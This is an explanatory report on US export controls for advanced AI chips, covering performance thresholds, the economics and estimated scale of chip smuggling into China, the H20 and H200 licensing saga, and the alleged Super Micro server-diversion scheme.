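# Export controls on advanced AI chips: smuggling, theft and illicit frontier training

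## How the chip controls work and what they restrict

US export controls on advanced AI chips determine who abroad may buy the processors that train and run the most capable AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which date from October 2022 and chiefly target China. The official reason for them is military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that models trained on such chips can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. An "advanced AI chip" is a processor that exceeds the performance limits in the rules, and the usual example is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia.

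*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reasons for controlling chips rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A government can deny someone chips. It can also count computing power, which gives a rough measure of what a developer can build.

### Why training takes thousands of chips

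Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called its weights, by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and correcting the numbers as it goes. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. The total number of operations is the training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

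The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari explains. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs roughly 3,250 of them, or about half as many if it can train on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. A run of 10^25 operations is no longer large. Ansari puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, which means a tenfold rise every 20 months or so, and a run of 10^26 operations takes 32,500 H100s for the same 90 days. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. By June 2025 the Colossus site of Elon Musk's company xAI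 held some 230,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more money, power and wiring. IFP estimated that a Chinese laboratory using H200s, a previous-generation chip, could match an American training cluster of current B300s at about 50% higher cost. The number of chips that get past the controls therefore matters at least as much as which model they are.

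Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia is the leading designer. By IFP's count, its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, was the main chip in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of graphics processors in December 2025. AMD sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Designers mostly rely on other companies for manufacturing, and Taiwan's TSMC makes both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China has its own chip designers, chiefly Huawei, but its manufacturing lags behind its design. IFP estimated China's AI chip output at 1–4% of American output in 2025 and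 forecast 1–2% for 2026, provided that the United States and its allies kept up their separate controls on chipmaking machines.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS compares chips from different companies by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The full definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). One multiplication plus the addition that follows counts as two operations. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. BIS ignores the doubled speed that manufacturers often advertise, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

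The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its 16-bit speed is 989 trillion operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives about the same TPP. This is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

A second test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine, using performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density reaches 5.92. Below that are two looser tiers, one starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, the other at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's H20, a Hopper chip with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, falls just under both tiers. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, on about 814 square millimetres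 of silicon, for a density of about 2.9.

The table gives the chips that matter in the cases to come. The speeds are Nvidia's published ones.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | Unrestricted until August 2022 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Unrestricted from launch until October 2023 |
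| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Unrestricted from launch until April 2025; licences promised that July |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Near-certain refusal until January 2026; some licensed sales later that year |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | Never approved |
| B300 | 4,500 | 54,000 | Never approved |

TPP is an imperfect measure of a chip's usefulness. By TPP, a B300 equals 3.4 H100s because its score is based on its speed on 4-bit numbers. On 8-bit work it equals only 2.3, and IFP found no sign by late 2025 that anyone was training large models in a way that exploited the 4-bit speed. Estimates in "H100-equivalents", the unit analysts use to add up different chips, also depend on which number format is used for the comparison. TPP also leaves out memory speed, which often limits a chip when it is running a finished model rather than training one. The H20 was therefore still competitive for some of that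 work despite its low TPP.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 American officials told Nvidia to stop selling the A100 and H100 to customers in China. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a general rule covering chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The rule initially restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 specifically to stay below this limit. Nvidia slowed the chips' data links without reducing their processing power, so Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 with the full TPP of an H100.

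BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and adding the density test. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." (The H20 came next, and it stayed legal for well over a year.)

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries, where BIS would normally approve applications. It would normally refuse them if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips were going somewhere else. The extension did not cover Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so an exporter could ship to an ordinary company there without a licence. This helps to explain why smugglers named those countries as false destinations in the prosecutions that Morrison Foerster's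 *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory itself to the controls, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes.

The most ambitious version of the controls was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January 2025, days before the administration left office. The rule would have required a licence, or an exception to one, for advanced chips exported anywhere in the world, and it added a control on the weights of certain closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS said that the rule could hinder American innovation and that it complicated diplomacy with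 partner countries. BIS promised a replacement but had not issued one by January 2026, when it instead began to consider H200 licences for China case by case.

### Licences, knowledge and resale

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export, re-export or other regulated transaction. According to Morrison Foerster, whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the country, the user and the use. The Entity List restricts users by naming organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence, so a listing can block a sale that would otherwise be lawful. The rules also cover transfers within a foreign country, so a company in Kuala Lumpur may need a BIS licence to resell its servers to a buyer in the same city.

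A seller's liability often depends on what it knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so, and may infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". Suppose a distributor receives an order for 500 servers from a three-month-old trading company with no data centre and no history in computing. The distributor has no proof that the servers are bound for China, but these warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, oblige it to ask questions. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay about $140 million over exports to China. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) points out that BIS based its side of the settlement on "high probability" as well as actual knowledge. Criminal cases are harder to bring, and are handled by the Justice Department,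 which pursues knowing or wilful misconduct.

Chips usually pass through several hands, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. The rest go through distributors, which supply many scattered resellers. Once a reseller has sold the chips on, Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible for where they end up, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert them. Diversion means moving a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country without the required licence. A reseller that diverts chips is liable even if it is foreign, because the chips remain under American jurisdiction wherever they go. But BIS can do little to a company in another country beyond imposing civil penalties, and prosecutors must gain custody of the people involved, often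 by extradition.

A weakness of the controls is that the companies with the most to lose and the best records are at the top of the chain, and their duty diminishes with each resale. At the bottom are small firms that may have existed for only a few months. The law also provides no way to find out where a chip is after the sale. Ansari argues that the controls assume someone can verify end use and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either.

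The chip controls do not require a licence for training itself. A Chinese company that trains a leading model on H800s it bought in mid-2023 has broken no American export rule by training it, while one that trains a poor model on smuggled B200s has dealt in unlawfully exported goods. Training matters under the rules mainly as an end use. A supplier may need a licence if it knows that its chips or services will help train models for, say, a military-intelligence agency. "Illicit frontier training" is therefore shorthand. It can mean training a leading model with chips or computing obtained in breach of export rules, or training one on another model's outputs in breach of the provider's terms of service, which is a matter of contract, not export law.

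### One input is an object, the other is a file

A chip can be in only one place, so a server that should be in Malaysia but is in Shenzhen leaves a gap in a Malaysian rack, which an inspector with a list of serial numbers can in principle find. When customs officers seize a shipment, the buyer has fewer chips. Chips also age, and IFP found that recent generations stayed in use for frontier training for about four years.

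Weights, code and model outputs differ from chips because they can be copied. A thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place and working, so the owner may learn of the theft only from access logs, or never. Seizing one copy does not remove the others. Outputs are even harder to protect because the provider constantly sends them to paying customers and has to work out which customers are collecting them to train a rival model. However, a stolen model is of little use without the chips to run it, so a shortage of chips limits what a thief can do with it.

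The same shortage raises the price that a buyer in China will pay for a way around it. There are five such ways:

- The buyer can smuggle, paying intermediaries to divert chips from countries where their sale was lawful.
- It can rent, using chips over a network in a data centre abroad, a practice that the US government moved to restrict in November 2026.
- It can distil, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one, collected through the same public interface that ordinary customers use.
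- It can steal the weights, or the trade secrets behind them, through a break-in or an insider.
- Or it can use domestic chips, which are legal for it to buy but scarce, and slower too: IFP rated the H200 about 32% faster than Huawei's best chip of late 2025, and Huawei's own plans showed no equal to it before the last quarter of 2027.

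## The 2025 ban on H20 sales to China: resale prices and the volume smuggled

A chip smuggler earns the difference between what a chip costs where its sale is lawful and what a buyer in China will pay for it. For Nvidia's H20, that difference changed abruptly in the spring of 2025. Chinese companies could legally buy the chip until then, and had imported almost $18 billion worth since early 2024, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In April the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence, and legal sales stopped until the Trump administration reversed the policy in July. If people smuggle chips because they cannot buy them legally, smuggling should have risen between April and July.

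The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the controls tightened, citing sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025) relayed the report for Reuters, which could not verify it independently. From May, several Chinese distributors were selling B200s to firms that equip data centres, and the newspaper called the B200 the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the market. One reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of the total. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 imports had totalled about 220,000 H100-equivalents over some five quarters. By that estimate, smugglers brought in about as much computing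 power during the ban as legal H20 sales had in an average quarter.

Buyers may have switched from legal H20s to smuggled chips because of the ban, but the evidence for that is weak. The Financial Times measured what was smuggled in during the ban, and nobody has a comparable count for the three months before it. Smuggling was already a big business while the H20 was on open sale. Gregory Allen said in written testimony to the House science committee that industry sources had told him of large-scale H100 operations by early 2024. Nvidia first shipped its Blackwell chips in large quantities in 2025, so smugglers would have had a better product to offer that spring even without the ban. The B200 also has about 15 times the TPP of the H20, which makes it an odd replacement. Some companies that lost access to H20s presumably did turn to the black market, but a company buying B200s in May may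 just as well have wanted them since their launch.

Legal H20 sales did not recover as expected after the July announcement that they would resume, so the episode offered no clear test of whether legal supply reduces smuggling. Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security, and Nvidia halted production while the delivery of about 700,000 promised chips remained uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. H20 sales in Nvidia's third quarter were about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* Epoch AI thinks that black-market demand dipped after the July announcement but cannot tell whether it recovered. That dip, if it was real, is the episode's best evidence that legal supply affects smuggling.

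### The smuggler's sum

Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the AI chip market, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Every smuggling case known at the time involved Nvidia chips. The US government can therefore reach nearly the whole trade with rules that bind one company and its partners. Nvidia could also refuse to supply a server builder that was careless about who its customers were.

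Because of the same concentration, buyers in China have no close substitute for the banned chips and will pay a large premium for them. Grunewald and Fist estimated in mid-2025 that the best banned chip was two to three times as fast for training as the best Chinese chip, and about seven times as fast as the best chip Nvidia could still export to China. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China, only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

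Concentration also means that a seller who looks closely at its buyers could lose a lot of revenue. A server builder earns the same money whether its machines stay in Malaysia or move on to Shenzhen. Under American law, only wilful violations carry criminal penalties, so a company does best, Grunewald and Fist argue, to carry out the minimum checks and otherwise know as little as possible. Nvidia disputes this and says that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". It has a point, since rampant smuggling could lead BIS to extend the ban to the countries that chips pass through, and Nvidia would lose those markets too. But that risk matters more to Nvidia than to a server builder's sales representative with a target to meet.

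A simple sum gives the losses a smuggler can bear. Suppose a cargo costs C, sells in China for P, and officers seize a share q of what the smuggler ships. The trade pays while

(1 − q) × P > C

and breaks even at q = 1 − C/P. Epoch AI lists two deals from 2024 with both prices. In one, a broker calling himself Mike handled 4,800 H100s that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. He could have lost 22% of such cargoes before the business stopped paying. In the other, about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million sold for $103 million, and the break-even was 51%.

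The margin on Nvidia's eight-chip B300 server has since changed a great deal. The table shows it, calculated the same way, using prices from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (a Reuters story from April 2026) and two later reports, Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* and Ferreira's (2026) *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

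| Date | US price of a B300 server | Price in China | Break-even share seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $500,000 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | 12% |
| April 2026 | about $550,000 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 45% |
| Later in 2026 | $400,000–550,000 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 50–64% |
| November 2026 | a fifth to a sixth of the Chinese price | up to $3.4 million | 80–83% |

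In late 2025, margins were so thin that losing 12% of their goods would have wiped out traders' profit. They must have expected to lose much less than that, so they can't have been very worried about customs. Then in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, and four industry sources told Reuters that black-market supply dried up. The higher prices suggest that enforcement was reducing the number of servers getting through. They also raise the reward for the remaining smugglers, who can now lose nearly half of each cargo, or more, and still break even.

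Enforcement was not the only cause, because Chinese companies also needed more chips to serve customers. Chinese models' share of worldwide use rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026, according to Morgan Stanley. The November prices need the most caution because they are asking prices. Resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had long been out of stock and that buyers who wanted something at once had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of foreign press reports. A new American rule on renting chips abroad had also just pushed customers towards renting inside China, where B300 rents rose by almost 10% in a few weeks while American rents fell by 7%.

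This calculation leaves out the smugglers' overheads. In one 2024 deal for about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, a broker in Malaysia helped the Chinese buyer to set up a shell company with its own website and rented space in a data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Such arrangements are cheap relative to the chips, and Grunewald and Fist found that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars. But overheads matter when the margin is thin. Fees of 5% of the resale price would cut the break-even on Mike's deal from 22% to 17%.

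Prison is harder to put a price on. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) stresses that wilful violations carry a serious risk of it. With fees F, a chance d of conviction, and a penalty that the smuggler would pay L to avoid, the condition becomes

(1 − q) × P − C − F − d × L > 0

The expected penalty, d × L, may outweigh everything else for an executive in California, but d is close to zero for a broker in Shenzhen whom no American court can reach.

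This is also why detection after delivery has a different effect from seizure. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. Using that 25% as q in the first formula would wrongly suggest that Mike was losing money. When customs officers stop a shipment, the smuggler loses the goods and the buyer never gets them. But when investigators piece the shipment together a year later, the smuggler already has the money and the chips are running in China, where it is legal to sell them. Late detection therefore raises d without changing q. The buyers keep their computing power, although detection can still close a route, and one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

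The US Bureau of Industry and Security had only $55 million for export enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases alone.

### How many chips got through

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so the published totals come from models. The most detailed is Epoch AI's estimate of April 2026. Epoch estimated the total in two ways, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains outside China (diversion) and the other on chips on sale inside China (resale). In principle the two estimates should agree, because somebody has to divert every smuggled chip and then pass it to a user.

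The diversion model starts from a list of a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. Together they come to some 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, the Super Micro indictment and the chips missing from the data centres of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI then makes two kinds of adjustment:

- It reduces the allegations, because some may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China. The general discount leaves a median of 80%, and individual cases get their own ranges. For Megaspeed the range runs from zero to 50,000 chips.
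- It scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has discovered. The assumed detection rate has a median of about 25%, with a 90% interval that the main text gives as 10–80% and a note as 10–60%.

The outcome is a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which Epoch AI infers by analogy from detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. By a rough calculation, a total of 530,000 H100-equivalents at 25% detection means that about 130,000 were both discovered and delivered. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 165,000 at 80% detection and 1.3 million at 10%.

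Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. The model treats sellers' volumes as partly correlated, as they would be in a real market. For 2025, it widens the range of sellers to 20–200. It then scales up the total to include chips that buyers import without going through visible dealers, assuming that dealers handle about 82%. The resulting median is 700,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

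For spring 2025, Epoch AI also raised the limit it assumed on how much one seller could move, to allow for operations the size of Gate of the Era. Any jump in its quarterly figures during the H20 ban therefore comes partly from the Financial Times report and is not independent evidence for it.

Epoch AI combines the models by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the two, with more weight on the diversion model. The median of these averages is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is closer to the higher of the two models' medians because both distributions have long upper tails, which pull the averages up. The combined median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about what the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total.

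The interval is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the uncertainty only if their errors are at least partly independent, but five of the dozen diversion cases also appear in the resale estimate.

Two earlier estimates were similar. Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled small shell companies that buy from resellers, and larger front companies that pose as cloud providers and divert part of what they order. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

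| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), as converted by Epoch AI | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips people smuggled. ChinaTalk counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100, whereas Grunewald and Fist thought about a third were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

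The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI took its 2024 seller numbers and most of its sales volumes from them too. Those figures rest on a Wall Street Journal report of about 70 distributors and a similar number that Grunewald and Fist found by searching Chinese websites. Both later estimates also use the Financial Times report and the Super Micro case. The Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

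ChinaTalk also compared its estimate of China's total computing power with that of a colleague who had worked it out from the needs of China's models, and both were about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This supports the total, of which smuggled chips are about a sixth. It provides little evidence for the smuggled amount, since a smaller figure for smuggling and a larger one for rented computing would give the same total.

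Documented purchases and shipments are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. The Financial Times' figure for three months is about 75 times the value of those shipments over three years.

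C4ADS could count only the chips that a document named, which explains the apparent contradiction. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) notes that buyers often bury chips in large contracts with many products, and a search of documents would also miss servers that smugglers label as tea or toys. The records therefore give a minimum for the trade in restricted chips. Some of the purchases may not involve recent smuggling, however. For example, a state institute's four A100s could have entered China legally before October 2022.

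### Did legal sales reduce smuggling?

The 2024 figures don't support the idea that if denying China chips encourages smuggling, selling them legally should reduce it. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China that year, according to a Reuters count cited by Grunewald and Fist, and smugglers still brought in roughly 140,000 better chips. A legal chip can replace a smuggled one only if it is good enough for the same job.

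The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS began reviewing applications case by case, where refusal had been almost certain before. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including customer screening. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff.

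Nvidia had hoped to start deliveries before mid-February 2026 and expected the first orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 H200s (Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, 2025). On 24 February, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Shipments still had not begun in April because the US and Chinese governments disagreed over the terms.

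By then Beijing was restricting sales as much as Washington was. Chinese officials had considered requiring companies to buy a set number of domestic chips for each H200. In July, according to the technology publication The Information, they told companies that they could import limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese chips for running models. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. But in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two people who spoke to Reuters and are cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

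Nvidia then stopped shipping the H200 and all other licensed Hopper chips to China, at least for the time being. It announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason. Sales of these chips in the previous quarter were $2.4 billion, only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

The idea that legal sales would curb smuggling has never had a fair test, because China's own import limits have kept legal supply small. Washington approved sales of the H200, but an American licence cannot end smuggling while those limits keep the chips scarce. The most useful evidence is the H200's black-market price, which plentiful legal imports would have lowered. By the end of October 2026, an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier. Small numbers of the chips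 were also reaching the mainland through intermediaries.

Replacing smuggling with legal sales might not help the controls, which are meant to limit China's computing power. Smuggling matters because it adds to that power, and legal sales do too. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia exports 3 million H200s in 2026. That is more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. Legal sales on that scale could end smuggling and still leave China with far more chips than before.

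### Do bans speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's main argument against the bans concerns their long-term effects. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told reporters in December 2025 that he supported export controls in general but that the restrictions had not slowed China down. He added that China would no longer accept deliberately weakened chips, according to Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* He had also argued that keeping American companies out of China could benefit their Chinese rivals. On this view, a ban gives Huawei a captive market, and the revenue pays for better chips. Some American officials reasoned similarly, hoping that H200 sales would slow China's push for independence while the United States kept Blackwell to itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

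McGuire replies that Huawei's output would fall further behind Nvidia's. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans implied that the gap would grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Huawei even planned for its 2026 chips to perform below its existing best. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027, as McGuire assumed, its total computing output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

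A ban on H20 sales helps Huawei if it lacks customers, but does little for it if it lacks the machines and memory to make more chips. The evidence for 2025 favours a shortage of machines and memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million processor dies that year but finish only 200,000–300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Separate controls cover both the memory and the best chipmaking machines, and these would stay in place whatever happened to sales of finished chips. The smuggling also suggests a shortage. In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, several China specialists said that Beijing would not need operations on this scale if it had comparable chips of its own. Nvidia's argument that a ban helps Huawei is stronger for the 2030s, because forecasts based on product plans stop in 2027 or 2028, and a decade of guaranteed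 customers could fund a lot of research.

But China seems determined to guarantee those customers whatever the United States does. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington offered in December 2025. That makes it harder to believe McGuire's view, reasonable just after the offer, that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judged in February that the new sales policy did not appear to be altering China's drive for its own chips. By December 2026 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese suppliers, Reuters reported. But in October Reuters had reported that the same three companies had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow,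 at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

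## The Super Micro servers: dummy machines and failed inspections

On 17 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York filed the indictment that preceded the jump in Chinese black-market prices. They made it public two days later. It concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into finished machines. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.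 The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court. No jury has heard the case, so the account of how the scheme worked comes from prosecutors, though Sun's plea confirms at least his own part in it.

### From a purchase order to China

The alleged scheme needed a buyer in a country where Super Micro could sell without a licence. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics company then moved the servers from their Super Micro packaging into unmarked boxes and sent them to China.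 To get the orders past Super Micro's internal reviews, the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false papers that named Company-1 as the end user.

In Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), people familiar with the matter identify Company-1 as OBON Corp. of Bangkok and name the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of several final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. OBON had earlier launched Siam AI, now Thailand's national AI cloud company, which says it had no part in the scheme. If OBON was the buyer, its link to a national AI programme would have made very large orders look less suspicious.

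By mid-2024 Company-1 was Super Micro's 11th-biggest customer, accounting for $99.7 million in revenue, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. Over 2024 and 2025 it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. That figure covers everything Company-1 ordered, though press reports often treat it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" went to China, but the only diversion they quantify is at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

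The AI Diffusion Rule, issued that January, was due to take effect on 13 May. According to the indictment, Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", and a few days later offered to ship 512 B200s by February. The rule never came into force, and if prosecutors are right, its main effect on this buyer was that the smugglers tried to speed up shipments before the deadline.

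### How each check failed

Super Micro's compliance staff were the first to look into Company-1, in an audit in late 2024. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who worked for Super Micro, to carry it out. According to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang also worked with Company-1's executives to manage auditors' access and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. A better audit would have bypassed the people under suspicion. An auditor chosen without the sales staff's input could have phoned the landlord and asked for the site's electricity bills. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the bills would have made it clear whether a few hundred of them were running there.

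Super Micro planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers were in China by then, and that Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun estimated that the job would need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, catering and a 20-seat shuttle bus from the hotel. During the inspection, a Super Micro auditor was elsewhere, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to the indictment, Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

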